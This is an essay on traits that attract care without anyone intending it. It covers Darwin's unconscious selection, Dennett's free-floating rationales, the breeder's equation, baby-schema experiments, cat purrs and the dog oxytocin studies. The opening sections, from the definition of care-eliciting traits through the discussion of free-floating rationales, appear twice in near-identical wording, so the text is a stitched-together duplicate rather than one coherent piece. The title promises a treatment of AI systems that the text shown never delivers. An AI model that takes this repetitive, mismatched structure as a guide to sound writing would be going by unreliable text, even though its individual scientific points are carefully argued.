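# Selection for traits that attract care without intent, in biology, culture and AI

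## What it means to select for care without intent

Care-eliciting traits are features that make others more likely to feed, protect, keep, fund or copy whatever has them. Possible examples include a puppy's large eyes and a nestling's open beak. People have also proposed flowers, teddy bears, popular stories and, more recently, the manners of AI systems. In many of these cases, nobody seems to have planned the effect. The bearer may be unaware of it, and the people who respond may only be choosing what they like. Their choices can still make the trait common. A trait can also become common for a different reason and only look as if it spread by attracting care, and it is hard to tell the two histories apart.

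Suppose a visitor to an animal shelter stops at a dog that looks up at her and raises its inner eyebrows. The movement makes the dog's eyes look larger, and to her it looks like pleading. She takes that dog home. One research team has measured whether shelter dogs that do this find homes sooner; assume for now that they do. Saying that the look evolved to win over people like her mixes up three questions.

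Did the dog, the bearer of the trait, intend the effect? Did the visitor, the chooser, intend to change dogs as a population? Does the look exist because of its effect on people? The answer to any one of these questions can be yes while the answers to the other two are no. A dog might raise its brows intending to get out of the kennel, using a muscle that dogs have for some unrelated reason. A visitor who wants a pet and has never thought about future dogs might still help change what dogs look like if enough other people share her taste. Watching the two of them that afternoon would not show how the look arose.

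### Darwin's three kinds of selection

In 1868 Darwin, in *The Variation of Animals and Plants Under Domestication*, sorted selection into methodical, unconscious and natural.

In methodical selection, a breeder systematically tries to bring a breed up to a predetermined standard. Saxon sheep farmers put each weaned lamb on a table, examined its wool and form, marked the best, and checked the marked animals twice more before choosing their breeding stock. English poultry judges ruled that the Spanish cock should carry its comb upright, and within four or five years all the good birds did. Silkworms changed more slowly. In a race that reached France in 1784, 100 of every 1,000 cocoons were yellow, and sixty-five generations of careful selection for white cocoons reduced that number only to 35.

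Unconscious selection occurs when people keep the animals they value and kill or neglect the rest, with no thought of altering the breed. The name is a little misleading, because the keeper chooses consciously and may be very particular. *On the Origin of Species* (1859) gives the example of a man who keeps pointers. He gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those, but he has "no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed". Darwin argued that over centuries this would change any breed, just as the stockbreeders Bakewell and Collins changed their cattle within their own lifetimes by doing the same thing more methodically. His confidence in this seems to have varied. Darwin Online's collation of the editions shows that "I cannot doubt" in the first edition became "we may infer" from 1861. By 1868 he was conceding that direct proof was difficult, though he thought the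 indirect evidence abundant.

The neatest piece of that evidence comes from two flocks of Leicester sheep, kept by a Mr Buckley and a Mr Burgess and descended from Bakewell's original stock. Neither owner brought in outside blood for more than fifty years, yet the agricultural writer William Youatt, in a passage of the *Origin* that Darwin Online reproduces, reported that the two flocks looked like quite different varieties. Neither owner could have expected or even wished for this result. The 1868 book gives a mechanism. A farmer has to slaughter some animals every year and save others, and if the same man chooses for decades, his tastes will shape the flock whether he means them to or not.

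The sheep are good evidence that a breed can split in two without anyone intending it. They are weaker evidence than they seem about the cause, and it remains a guess that the owners' taste was responsible. Youatt gave an impression but no measurements, and Darwin offers no record of what either owner liked in a sheep. Two closed flocks can also diverge by chance, because in a small population the accidents of which animals breed change the mix of inherited traits (genetic drift).

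There is no sharp line between unconscious and methodical selection, and only the extreme cases are easy to classify. The fancier who first bred from a pigeon with an unusually developed tail wanted more such tails, but he had no idea that this would lead to the fantail. Darwin suspected that a fantail would have astonished him but not pleased him. Similarly, bulldogs became smaller after bull-baiting ended, but Darwin thought nobody had decided to create a smaller dog; people wanted something different from their dogs, so they chose differently from one litter to the next.

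Natural selection needs no chooser. The individuals best suited to their conditions tend to survive and breed, even among farm animals, and sometimes against the farmer's wishes. In *The Evolution of Culture*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett treats methodical and unconscious selection as special cases of natural selection in which human activity is one of the main pressures on the population. His example is the white-tailed deer of New England, which early hunters knew for the white tail it flashed as it ran. The deer now seldom do this and more often hide, apparently because the flash made a good target for guns. If that is right, hunters who deliberately chose which deer to shoot made the deer harder to find, which none of them wanted.

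On this view, domestication need not involve a plan either. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, define it as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to an environment that human activity creates. They call a population domestic once it cannot sustain itself outside that environment. The definition is contentious, and Brookshire (2025) reports that it includes dogs and bedbugs but excludes horses and pigs. Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, instead describes a specialised partnership in which one species controls the fitness of another in return for resources or services, which allows insects to count as domesticators. The two definitions differ considerably, but both reject human intention as the criterion for domestication.

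### Reasons that nobody had in mind

Ants carry their dead out of the nest. This keeps the nest hygienic, but the ants are reacting to a chemical cue and have no concept of hygiene or death. Dennett calls this kind of reason a free-floating rationale, meaning a reason why a trait exists that neither the bearer nor anyone else ever had in mind. "The rationale is not theirs, but Mother Nature's", he writes, and he adds elsewhere that Mother Nature is not an actual agent. Similarly, a taste for sugar helped our ancestors, and cooks and farmers have built a great deal of culture on it, but nobody eats cake in order to leave more descendants.

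Flowers are a non-human example of a trait that attracts help without intent. Many plants depend on insects for pollination, the transfer of pollen from the male part of a flower to the female part of the same flower or another one. A bee that visits a bright flower for nectar also moves some pollen. The flower is bright because the colour brings bees, but the plant has no mind to understand that reason, and the bee is only after food.

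One objection to the term is that it is redundant. Once somebody has described the pattern (these variants left more offspring than those, in these conditions), adding that there was a free-floating reason predicts nothing new. Dennett responds by comparing such reasons to centres of gravity. Asteroids had these long before any physicist thought of the idea, and there is nothing mysterious about saying so. I think the objection is correct about prediction, but the term is still useful because it lets us say that a trait has a point without implying that anyone saw it.

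## What it means to select for care without intent

Care-eliciting traits make others more likely to feed, protect, keep, fund or copy whatever bears them. Proposed examples include a puppy's large eyes, a nestling's open beak, flowers, teddy bears, popular stories and, more recently, the manners of AI systems. In many of these cases, nobody seems to have planned the effect. A trait can become common this way even if its bearer is unaware of the effect and the people who respond are only choosing what they like. A trait can also become common for another reason and only look as if it spread by attracting care, and the two histories are hard to tell apart.

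Suppose a visitor to an animal shelter stops at a dog that looks up with the inner ends of its eyebrows raised, and she takes it home. The movement makes a dog's eyes look larger, and to her it looks like pleading. One research team has measured whether shelter dogs that do this find homes sooner; assume that they do. Saying that the look evolved to win over people like her mixes up three questions.

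Did the dog, the bearer of the trait, intend the effect? Did the visitor, the chooser, intend to change dogs as a population? Does the look exist because of its effect on people? The answer to any one of these questions can be yes while the answers to the others are no. A dog might raise its brows to get out of the kennel, using a muscle that dogs have for some unrelated reason. A visitor who wants a pet and has never thought about future dogs might still help to change what dogs look like if enough other people share her taste. Watching the two of them that afternoon would not settle why the look exists.

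### Darwin's three kinds of selection

In 1868 Darwin, in *The Variation of Animals and Plants Under Domestication*, sorted selection into methodical, unconscious and natural.

In methodical selection, a breeder systematically tries to bring a breed up to a predetermined standard. Saxon sheep farmers put each weaned lamb on a table, examined its wool and form, marked the best, and examined the marked animals twice more before choosing which to breed. English poultry judges ruled that the Spanish cock should carry its comb upright, and within four or five years all the good birds did. Other changes took longer. In a race of silkworms that reached France in 1784, breeders wanted white cocoons, but a hundred in every thousand were yellow, and sixty-five generations of careful selection only reduced that number to thirty-five.

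Unconscious selection happens when people keep the animals they value and kill or neglect the rest, with no thought of altering the breed. The name is slightly misleading, because they choose each animal deliberately and may be very particular. *On the Origin of Species* (1859) gives the example of a man who keeps pointers. He gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those, but he has "no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed". Darwin argued that over centuries this would change any breed, just as the stockbreeders Bakewell and Collins changed their cattle within their own lifetimes by doing the same thing more methodically. His confidence in this seems to have varied. The first edition has "I cannot doubt", which Darwin Online's collation of the editions shows was changed to "we may infer" from 1861. By 1868 he was conceding that direct proof was difficult, though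 he thought the indirect evidence abundant.

The neatest piece of that evidence comes from two flocks of Leicester sheep, kept by a Mr Buckley and a Mr Burgess. Both flocks descended from Bakewell's original stock, and for more than fifty years neither owner brought in outside blood. Yet according to a passage of the *Origin* reproduced on Darwin Online, the agricultural writer William Youatt reported that the two flocks looked like quite different varieties. Neither owner could have expected or even wished for this result. The 1868 book supplies a mechanism. A farmer has to slaughter some animals every year and save others, and if the same man chooses for decades, his tastes will mark the flock whether he means them to or not.

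The sheep are good evidence that a breed can split in two without anyone intending it, but they are weaker evidence about the cause than they first appear. Youatt gave an impression and no measurements, and Darwin offers no record of what either owner liked in a sheep. Two closed flocks can also grow apart by chance, because in a small population the accidents of who breeds change the mix of inherited traits (genetic drift). It is therefore still a guess that the owners' tastes caused the split.

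Unconscious selection blends gradually into methodical selection, so only the extreme cases are easy to classify. The fancier who first bred from a pigeon with an unusually developed tail wanted more such tails, but he didn't know that this would lead to the fantail. Darwin suspected that a fantail would have astonished him without pleasing him. Bulldogs changed in a similar way after bull-baiting ended. Darwin thought that nobody had decided then to create a smaller dog; people's wants had changed, and so they chose differently from each litter.

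Natural selection needs no chooser. The individuals best suited to their conditions tend to survive and breed, even among farm animals, and sometimes against the farmer's wishes. In his essay *The Evolution of Culture*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett treats methodical and unconscious selection as special cases of natural selection in which human activity is one of the main pressures on the population. His example is the white-tailed deer of New England, which early hunters knew for the white tail it flashed as it ran. The deer now seldom do this and more often hide, apparently because the flash made a good target for guns. If that is right, the hunters chose which deer to shoot but made deer harder to find without wanting to.

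Domestication need not be planned either, and two recent definitions of it do not require human intention. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, define it as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to an environment created by human activity, and they call a population domestic once it cannot sustain itself anywhere else. This definition is contentious. Brookshire (2025) reports that it includes dogs and bedbugs but excludes horses and pigs. Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, prefers to define it as a specialised partnership in which one species controls the fitness of another in return for resources or services, which allows insects to count as domesticators.

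### Reasons that nobody had in mind

Ants carry their dead out of the nest. This is good hygiene, but the ants are reacting to a chemical cue and have no concept of hygiene or death. Dennett calls the reason for such behavior a free-floating rationale, meaning a reason why a trait exists that neither its bearer nor anyone else ever had in mind. The human taste for sugar also has such a rationale. It helped our ancestors, and cooks and farmers have built a great deal of culture on it, but people don't eat cake in order to leave more descendants. Dennett writes that "the rationale is not theirs, but Mother Nature's", using "Mother Nature" as a figure of speech and not to refer to an actual agent.

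Flowers are an example that involves no humans. Many plants depend on insects for pollination, the transfer of pollen from the male part of a flower to the female part of the same flower or another one. A bee that visits a bright flower gets nectar and moves some pollen. The rationale for the colour is that it attracts bees, but the plant has no mind to understand this, and the bee is only looking for food.

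The term "free-floating rationale" lets us say that there is a reason for a trait without implying that anyone thought of it. Some readers find the term redundant once we have described which variants left more offspring and in what conditions, and they are right that it predicts nothing new. Dennett answers by comparing these reasons to centres of gravity, which aren't mysterious even though asteroids had them long before any physicist thought of the idea.

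That distinction is easy to lose. According to *Natural selection according to Darwin*, the first edition of the *Origin* habitually treats natural selection as an intelligent agent, "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) describes it as something much less intelligent, a filter. A suitable variant will tend to spread if it appears, but nothing guarantees that it will. Dennett was replying to a critic, Ringen, who had used the example of snails and a parasite that castrates them to argue that principles of good design predict the snails will evolve the best response. Dennett replied that they might or might not. The snails might die out and take the parasite with them, or the two might continue in a half-stable cycle indefinitely.

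A good reason that somebody thinks of afterwards is weak evidence about how a trait arose. Farmers now raise nearly all chickens for food, but that does not appear to be why people first kept them. Lord and colleagues describe a history in which dry rice farming attracted red junglefowl more than 500 years before chicken became part of the human diet.

### Learning within one lifetime

The shelter dog's look may be learned rather than evolved. Perhaps the dog once happened to raise its brows while somebody was eating, got some of the food, and has done the same ever since. This kind of learning doesn't require intent either.

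Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, compares this kind of learning to Darwin's unconscious selection. The psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in small puzzle boxes, which they could escape by pressing a bar or sliding a latch, and rewarded them with a bit of fish when they got out. The cats generally escaped faster as the trials went on. Thorndike concluded that the reward strengthened whatever response had come before it, without any sudden insight, and he called this principle the law of effect. B. F. Skinner later drew the parallel with evolution: accidental variations in behaviour persist because of their consequences, much as accidental variations in bodies do. The parallel is real, but learning changes a single animal, and its habit dies with it unless another animal has copied it.

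Teaching a dog to gaze at a face takes little equipment. In *Effect of Intranasal Oxytocin Administration on Human-Directed Social Behaviors*, an experimenter stood beside a container of cooked liver that the dog could see but not reach. In three two-minute trials, she gave the dog a piece each time it looked at her face for at least a second. Many households do something similar, less systematically, when they feed a dog that looks at them during dinner.

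Outside the laboratory, the evidence is more suggestive than firm. *The Begging Strategy of Andean Dogs* (Finzi, Rava and D'Aniello, 2023) describes dogs that wait beside an unpaved mountain road in Bolivia for bread that travellers throw from their vehicles. The researchers drove the road in 1995 and noted where each dog lay. Almost all the dogs (96.3%) were alone, so they did not have to share. Of the 64 sightings at bends, 52 were on the outer edge, where drivers have to slow down and can see the dog from a distance. The researchers conclude that the dogs had learned where they were likely to get food. That is plausible, since a dog could hardly know the good bends by instinct alone. But the researchers did not observe the dogs learning, and another 45 sightings were on straight stretches, where cars pass quickly. They also acknowledge that they know of no scientific reports on the common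 belief that feeding a begging dog makes it beg more.

None of this rules out intent. Researchers test for it by checking whether an animal takes account of its audience, keeps trying when its first attempt fails, and then tries something new. *Are Dogs Able to Communicate with Their Owners about a Desirable Food* cites experiments in which dogs preferred to beg from a person who was paying attention, and one in which dogs kept signalling after a person gave them an unfamiliar object instead of the toy they wanted, though they tried no new signals. In *Disentangling help-seeking and giving up*, dogs with an unsolvable problem looked mostly at their owners for help with the box, but for the toy they looked more at the experimenter who had last handled their reward. If past rewards alone explained the gazing, the pattern should have been the same in both cases.

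So a dog may well be doing more than repeating a habit. But even if it intends to get a sausage, it has no intentions about the future of dogs, and wanting the sausage doesn't explain why it has a muscle that lifts the brow. The explanations can also all be true together, since a dog can learn when to use an evolved movement and use it on purpose.

### How far a preference can shift a population

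People's choices among dogs can change later generations only if puppies inherit some of the difference people respond to. Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait that selection can pass on to the next generation.

LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* derives the standard formula from a comparison of parents and offspring. Take the average of each pair of parents, plot the offspring against it, and h² is the slope of the line. Now let S, the selection differential, be the amount by which the animals that reproduce exceed the average of the whole population before selection. Their offspring will then exceed that old average by only a fraction h² of S. Calling this shift R, the response to selection, gives the breeder's equation:

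R = h²S

In a made-up example, the dogs in a population average 5 inner brow raises in a two-minute meeting with a stranger. People feed and keep the dogs that do it more, and the dogs that go on to breed average 7, so S is 7 − 5 = 2. If h² is 0.25, R is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the puppies average 5.5 once grown. They don't inherit the other three quarters of their parents' advantage because it came from things that parents do not reliably pass on, such as what each dog had learned. Ten generations of the same selection would add 5 brow raises if the preference and the heritability stayed the same.

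The formula also shows how a strong preference can have little or no effect on the next generation. Walsh (2016) notes that when heritability is close to zero, so is the response, however strong the selection. If dogs differ in their pleading looks only because some have been rewarded with food more often, visitors can choose the pleading ones for centuries and the puppies will be no different. If the choice affects only which females breed, S is the average of 2 for the mothers and 0 for the fathers, and the response in the invented example falls to 0.25. S also counts only animals that reproduce, so if a shelter neuters every dog before it leaves, a visitor's choice contributes nothing to S, even if it transforms that dog's life.

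The arithmetic is less accurate for real populations. Heywood (2005), in *An Exact Form of the Breeder's Equation*, points out that heritability as biologists usually calculate it only approximates the true slope between parents and offspring, and that in some of his models it predicts the response to selection badly. For claims about care, it matters more that the equation doesn't show which trait people selected. It would give the same 0.5 if people had never noticed eyebrows and had kept the friendliest dogs, which happened to raise their brows more.

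### Four links between a response and a trait

*Teleonomy*, a paper on purpose in biology, restates Darwin's general argument, which requires that organisms vary in heritable ways and that some variations make a difference in the struggle for life. Anyone who claims that a trait was selected because it attracts care has to specify which difference mattered, and to whom. The claim holds only if all four of the following are true.

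1. Choosers respond to the trait.
2. Their response changes which bearers survive, reproduce or leave copies.
3. The trait passes on, through genes or through copying.
4. The trait became common for that reason.

We can have good evidence that a trait affects how people treat an animal without any evidence that the animal has more offspring as a result, or that the offspring inherit the trait. Darwin tells of a heifer at a sale in southern Africa whose lowing pleased the buyers so much that they bid against one another, and she fetched a considerable price. Her voice certainly affected how people treated her, but the anecdote doesn't establish whether she then had more calves than a heifer with an ordinary voice, or whether the calves sounded like her.

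Cultural traits spread by copying rather than through genes. A meme, in Richard Dawkins's sense, is a unit of culture, such as a tune, story or phrase, that spreads as people copy it. Dennett imagines an early human who idly bangs on a log, finds the noise slightly better than silence, and sets others drumming along. The habit could spread through a whole community without being useful to anyone. The violin is a better documented case. Wasserman describes research on the sound holes of 470 instruments, which became more powerful as they changed over several centuries from the round openings of medieval fiddles to the familiar f shape. The researchers think that small copying errors by craftsmen, together with a preference for the louder results, could account for this. If so, the modern design emerged without any maker aiming for it, even though each violin was built deliberately.

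The hardest thing to establish is whether a trait became common because of how the choosers responded to it. The main alternative explanation is that the trait is a byproduct, which changed because it was tied to another trait under selection. Breeding experiments with foxes are a famous example of such correlated changes. According to Darwin, growers of the garden stock chose plants solely for their flowers, yet the seeds came to differ greatly in colour. As a rough check, he looked at whether the change was greatest in the part people cared about, as it should be if their choices drove it. He grew seven varieties of radish close together and found that the roots differed greatly in colour and shape, but he could see no difference in the leaves, flowers or seeds. Cabbages, which people grow for their leaves and stems, varied in just those parts and had much the same flowers.

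This check is sensible but can mislead. Modern wheat and barley have larger grains than the crops of prehistoric Switzerland, and Darwin took that as proof that farmers had unconsciously selected their crops for thousands of years. The inference looks safe because people value the grain. But Lord and colleagues cite an analysis of archaeological grain measurements which suggests that large grains came from competition between seedlings in the conditions farming had created, rather than from selection for yield.

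A better approach would be to compare the present population with its ancestors, but Lord and colleagues point out that this is almost never possible. The wild ancestor is usually unknown or extinct, and any surviving wild population has kept evolving too. The exception they give is long-term experiments in which researchers keep some of the original stock. In one such study, researchers selected budding yeast for fast growth over about 10,000 generations. Because they had stored early samples, they could show which mutations had caused the change.

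## Experiments on how people respond to cuteness

The first of the four links is the easiest to test in a laboratory, because an experimenter can change only one feature of a face or a sound and ask people what they think of it. Much of this work goes back to Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour. He proposed in 1943 that certain features of small children make people feel tender towards them and want to look after them. He called these features the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema.

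### Lorenz's list

*Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) translates Lorenz's seven-item list from the German: a large, thick head; a domed forehead that dominates the face; large eyes below the middle of the skull; short, thick limbs with large hands and feet; a rounded body; soft, elastic skin; and chubby cheeks. Lorenz later added clumsy movement. Most researchers since then have used a shorter list that covers only the face and usually includes a small nose and mouth, which Lorenz's text doesn't mention.

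Lorenz's well-known drawing puts four heads that people find lovable (a child, a jerboa, a Pekingese dog and a robin) beside four that they don't (a man, a hare, a hound and a golden oriole). Only the child is young, though the drawing is easy to misread as a comparison of young animals with adults. Lorenz thought that a young animal is cute only to the degree that it has the features on his list, and an adult can have them too.

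Many later researchers have compared responses to pictures of babies and adults and attributed the difference to baby schema. People look at the babies sooner and for longer, but any difference between babies and adults could explain this. To test Lorenz's list, researchers have to vary the listed features in pictures of the same baby. Lorenz didn't do this himself, and he relied on his own observations without measuring anything.

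### Altering photographs of babies

Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009), in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*, took 40 photographs of babies aged 7 to 13 months and measured the width of each face and the relative size of its forehead, eyes, nose and mouth. They converted each measurement to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the average:

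z = (measurement − mean) / standard deviation

One eye, for example, was on average 18.5% as wide as the face, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. A baby whose eye was 20.3% as wide as the face would score (20.3 − 18.5) / 0.9 = 2. For the nose and mouth, a smaller measurement counts as more baby schema. The face's score is the average over all the features.

The researchers then used morphing software to make a high and a low version of 17 of the babies. They kept every feature within two standard deviations of the average so the faces would still look normal. The high versions scored 1.0 on average and the low ones −1.1. One group of students rated how cute each baby was, on a scale from 1 to 5, and a different group rated how much they would like to take care of it. After exclusions, 62 students remained in the first group and 44 in the second.

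Ratings of cuteness and of the desire to give care were both highest for the high versions and lowest for the low ones. Women and men agreed about which babies were cute. Women wanted to look after the high versions more than the unaltered babies, but men showed no clear difference between those two.

This is good evidence that people respond to the features themselves. The experiment compared each baby with other versions of itself, so hair or eye colour can't explain the result, and nobody who rated care had just rated the same picture for cuteness. It is weaker evidence of how people would act. The students knew they would see each baby in several versions, so some may have guessed the purpose. They also only had to click on a number, which takes much less effort than looking after a baby.

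It is also unclear which features matter most, because the software changed them together. Kawaguchi and Waller cite several studies in which eye size alone had little to do with how cute people found a face.

In a second study, *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women* (2009), Glocker, Langleben and colleagues showed the same pictures to 16 women without children in a brain scanner. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, increased with baby schema. It was higher for the high versions than for the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of a drive to give care. That is plausible, but they also note that the larger structure containing this region is active when people cooperate or give to charity, so the scans alone don't show what the women wanted to do.

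Later results have been mixed. According to Kawaguchi and Waller, another group ran two similar studies with mothers and found no difference in brain response between high and low versions. Having children may change the response, but nobody has established that.

The scans also don't show that the response is innate. Glocker and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate natural selection from culture, and all 16 women had babysat or grown up with a younger sibling. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, found the effect in children aged 3 to 6, but children that age have already seen many cartoons, which could have shaped their responses. Babies aged three and a half and six months looked longer at an adult's face than at an infant's when given a choice between the two.

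### Cats, dogs and cars

People also respond to infant features in animals. Archer and Monton (2010), in *Preferences for Infant Facial Features in Pet Dogs and Cats*, asked 163 people to rate the attractiveness of 18 photographs from 1 to 7. Puppies averaged 5.66 and human babies 5.64. Adult cats averaged 4.64 with infant features and 3.37 without them. The difference was much smaller for adult dogs, which averaged 5.16 with infant features and 4.91 without them.

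Each of these averages comes from only two photographs, so they are weak evidence that people care more about a baby face in a cat than in a dog. One unattractive cat could account for much of the difference, and the researchers had edited one of the plain cats to make sure it lacked infant features. Pet owners rated pets of every kind higher than other people did, whether or not the pets had baby faces.

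Little (2012), in *Manipulation of Infant-Like Traits Affects Perceived Cuteness*, avoided the problem of comparing different animals by altering the same faces. He used the difference between human adult and infant faces to make pictures of babies, adults and cats look more infant-like or more adult-like. People found the infant-like versions cuter in all three cases, by similar amounts.

What people like in these pictures of cats may have little to do with what kittens look like. In the photographs that Borgi and colleagues measured, human babies had wider eyes relative to their faces than adults did (0.19 against 0.17). Kittens had slightly narrower eyes than adult cats by the same measure (0.15 against 0.16), and puppies did not differ from adult dogs. So software that enlarges a kitten's eyes makes it look more like a human baby and less like a kitten. Breeding cats for large eyes would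 not necessarily preserve kitten features into adulthood.

Objects can also benefit from people's response to infant features. Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011), in *Isn't It Cute*, gave cars a more babylike appearance, partly by enlarging their headlights, and recorded the facial muscle activity of 57 people as they looked at them. People responded more warmly to the altered cars than to the originals, and still did so when they saw them again. Teddy bears with infant features also received higher ratings in Archer and Monton's study, though only one of the two pairs showed a difference. A preference that evolved for infants can evidently benefit objects that played no part in its evolution.

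The generalisation has limits. When researchers measured baby schema in the faces of Barbary macaques, it did not predict how cute or young the monkeys looked to people. Monkeys with more baby schema looked healthier and more female.

### The cry in a cat's purr

People also give care in response to things they don't find cute. For *The cry embedded within the purr* (2009), McComb, Taylor and colleagues recorded cats purring while seeking food and in other situations, then played the purrs to people at the same volume. Listeners found the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant, even if they had never owned a cat. The study used ten cats and fifty listeners, according to Scientific American's *Manipulative meow*.

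The researchers found a higher component within the low purr that resembles a cry or a meow. Why Evolution Is True's *A cat's "solicitation purr" contains a cry* (2015) puts its frequency at 220 to 520 hertz. When the researchers resynthesised the purrs without this component but otherwise unchanged, listeners found them much less urgent, which is strong evidence that the component makes the purr sound urgent. The further claim that the purr exploits a human sensitivity to crying babies rests on the similarity in pitch between this component and a baby's cry. The experiment did not measure whether listeners would feed the cat, although McComb's own cat often wakes her with this purr.

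She suggests that the purr works better than plain meowing, which is likely to get a cat thrown out of the bedroom. If so, each cat could learn it separately. The veterinary researcher Tony Buffington told Scientific American that an animal so dependent on people will try various signals and keep whatever works. Evolution may also have contributed. Nautilus' *How We Changed Cat Sounds Forever* describes recordings of 21 cats in Berlin homes and shelters, and reports that cats seem to have modified their meows over millennia with people. The purr experiment can't show whether the habit is learned or inherited, because it tested the listeners and not the cats' ancestry.

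### Gaze and oxytocin

Nagasawa, Mitsui and colleagues (2015) proposed a more specific mechanism for dogs in *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds*. It involves oxytocin, a hormone that plays a part in birth, nursing and the bond between mother and infant. They suggested that a dog's gaze raises its owner's oxytocin, that the owner then treats the dog more affectionately, and that this affection raises the dog's oxytocin and makes it gaze more. They thought dogs had acquired this loop during domestication.

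Researchers measured oxytocin in the urine of dogs and their owners before and after they spent 30 minutes together. It rose in the dogs that gazed longest at their owners, and in those owners. The researchers repeated the procedure with hand-reared wolves and found no such rise. In a second experiment, they gave dogs oxytocin and then recorded the dogs' behaviour and the owners' hormone levels.

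The claim about domestication depends on the comparison with wolves, which is the weakest part of the study. Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data in a commentary that shares the study's main title, *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*. Women made up 82% of the dog owners but only 55% of the wolf owners. Oxytocin rose in women with either animal but stayed level or fell slightly in men. The owner's sex had a larger effect than the animal's species, though the effect of sex narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

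Nagasawa and colleagues also made a statistical mistake. They found a significant correlation between gaze and the owner's oxytocin in dogs but not in wolves, and concluded that the species differed. To show that, they needed to test the difference itself. Kekecs and colleagues did, and found no significant difference. With only 11 wolves, the original test had a 71% chance of missing a correlation as strong as the one in dogs. Kekecs and colleagues estimated that an adequate comparison would need 44 wolves and 44 dogs.

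Later work has not restored support for the domestication claim. Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues (2017), in *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*, found that oxytocin also makes dogs of ancient Japanese breeds gaze more. This supports one step of the loop, but the study included no wolves. Wirobski, Range and colleagues (2021) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs' increased oxytocin release*. A dog and its owner may well affect each other's hormones, but that could be because they have lived together for years.

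Oxytocin is also a poor proxy for the wish to give care. In *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces*, Bos, Spencer and Montoya (2018) found that giving oxytocin to 23 women without children weakened their response to babies in several brain regions involved in reward and emotion. The researchers had expected it to strengthen the response.

### Care or company

Lorenz thought that cuteness prompts people to give care. The psychologists Gary Sherman and Jonathan Haidt argued in *Cuteness and Disgust* (2011) that it prompts them to engage socially, for example by playing, and that care may follow. Discover magazine quotes someone without children who smiles at a cute child and hopes for a smile in return, which is a social response rather than an offer of care.

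Glocker and colleagues asked students how much they would like to take care of each baby, but not how much they would like to play with it. A student who only wanted to spend time with the baby might have given the same rating as one who wanted to care for it, so the ratings can't show which of the two views is right.

Research on mothers gives some support to Sherman and Haidt. In a study that Kawaguchi and Waller cite, mothers of more attractive babies were more affectionate and playful with them, while mothers of less attractive babies tended to do more routine caregiving. If cuteness directly prompted feeding and washing, one might expect more attractive babies to receive more routine care. But the study did not alter the babies' faces, and an unwell baby may both look less attractive and need more routine care. Evidence from dogs is just as ambiguous, because people find puppies most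 attractive at about the age of weaning, when puppies can both play with people and eat food that people give them.

The two views make different predictions about when a trait will spread. If cuteness mainly attracts company, it will spread only where company leads to food, protection or a home, because being a pleasant playmate doesn't help an animal leave more offspring if it goes hungry. The purr, by contrast, sounds less pleasant but still appears to get the cat fed.

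### When appeal harms the bearer

Flat-faced dogs have a short muzzle, a wide, rounded skull, a prominent forehead and large, protruding eyes. Apart from the muzzle, this is close to Lorenz's description of a baby's head. Sheidin, Asaad and colleagues note in *Analysis of human-oriented facial signals of the domestic dog* (2026) that these breeds remain widely popular although the public increasingly knows about their health problems. The shape of the skull may limit the dogs' facial movements, making it harder for people to tell what the dogs feel.

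When people buy flat-faced puppies, they give breeders a reason to produce more of them. Flat faces can therefore become common even though the dogs suffer for them, because selection depends on how many puppies a dog leaves, not on how well it breathes. The breeder may be selecting methodically for a flat face even if the buyer only wants a pet. It is less certain how much of the demand comes from the dogs' babylike faces, since people may also choose these dogs because they are small or because their friends have one.

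Sheidin and colleagues tracked the eyes of 44 engineering students as they looked at four photographs of Boston Terriers, which have flat faces, and four of Jack Russell Terriers, which don't. For each photograph, the students judged whether someone was calling the dog, playing with it, leaving it or threatening it. They looked at the Boston Terriers' facial features for about 45% longer than the Jack Russells'. Each fixation lasted about as long for both breeds, but the students returned to the flat faces more often.

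This is not evidence that the students liked the Boston Terriers more. The largest difference was in looks at the ears, which aren't on Lorenz's list, and the eyes received a smaller share of visits in the Boston Terriers (42% against 50%). The researchers suspect that flat faces take more effort to read. That explanation is tentative, because each breed had only one photograph per situation and every student saw the photographs in the same order, beginning with two Boston Terriers. The researchers had also told the students that the study was about extremely short-nosed dogs.

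Appeal may also affect which wild animals people pay to protect. Kawaguchi and Waller cite an experiment in which people making hypothetical adoptions and donations preferred cuter infants, whatever their species. But the participants spent no money, and real conservation budgets also depend on how much land an animal needs and how close it is to extinction. A large mammal could receive more than a beetle for those reasons alone.

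If appeal directs conservation donations, it could determine which species survive without making any of them cuter. A donation that protects a forest for pandas helps every panda in it, however round its face, so the selection differential for round faces in the breeder's equation would be zero. Flat-faced dogs are different because buyers and breeders choose among individuals and breeds.

### From liking a face to explaining it

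These experiments can establish the first of the four links but seldom the others, because a rating takes a few seconds while a population takes generations to change. A few findings hint at effects on survival. Kawaguchi and Waller cite a study in which premature babies whom nurses rated as more attractive thrived better. The nurses may have given them more attention, but healthier babies may also look better. For dogs, data on how long those that raise their inner brows wait in a shelter at least measure an outcome that matters to the animal.

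There is even less evidence from other species. Kawaguchi and Waller know of no study that tests whether an animal's facial features affect how much members of its own species invest in it, or whether they abandon it. Chimpanzees look longer at infant faces than at adult faces, but much of this depends on the infants' colouring, which is not part of baby schema. People are also drawn to the young of gulls, penguins and other species whose young need parental care, though the looks of these young are very unlikely to have evolved to appeal to humans.

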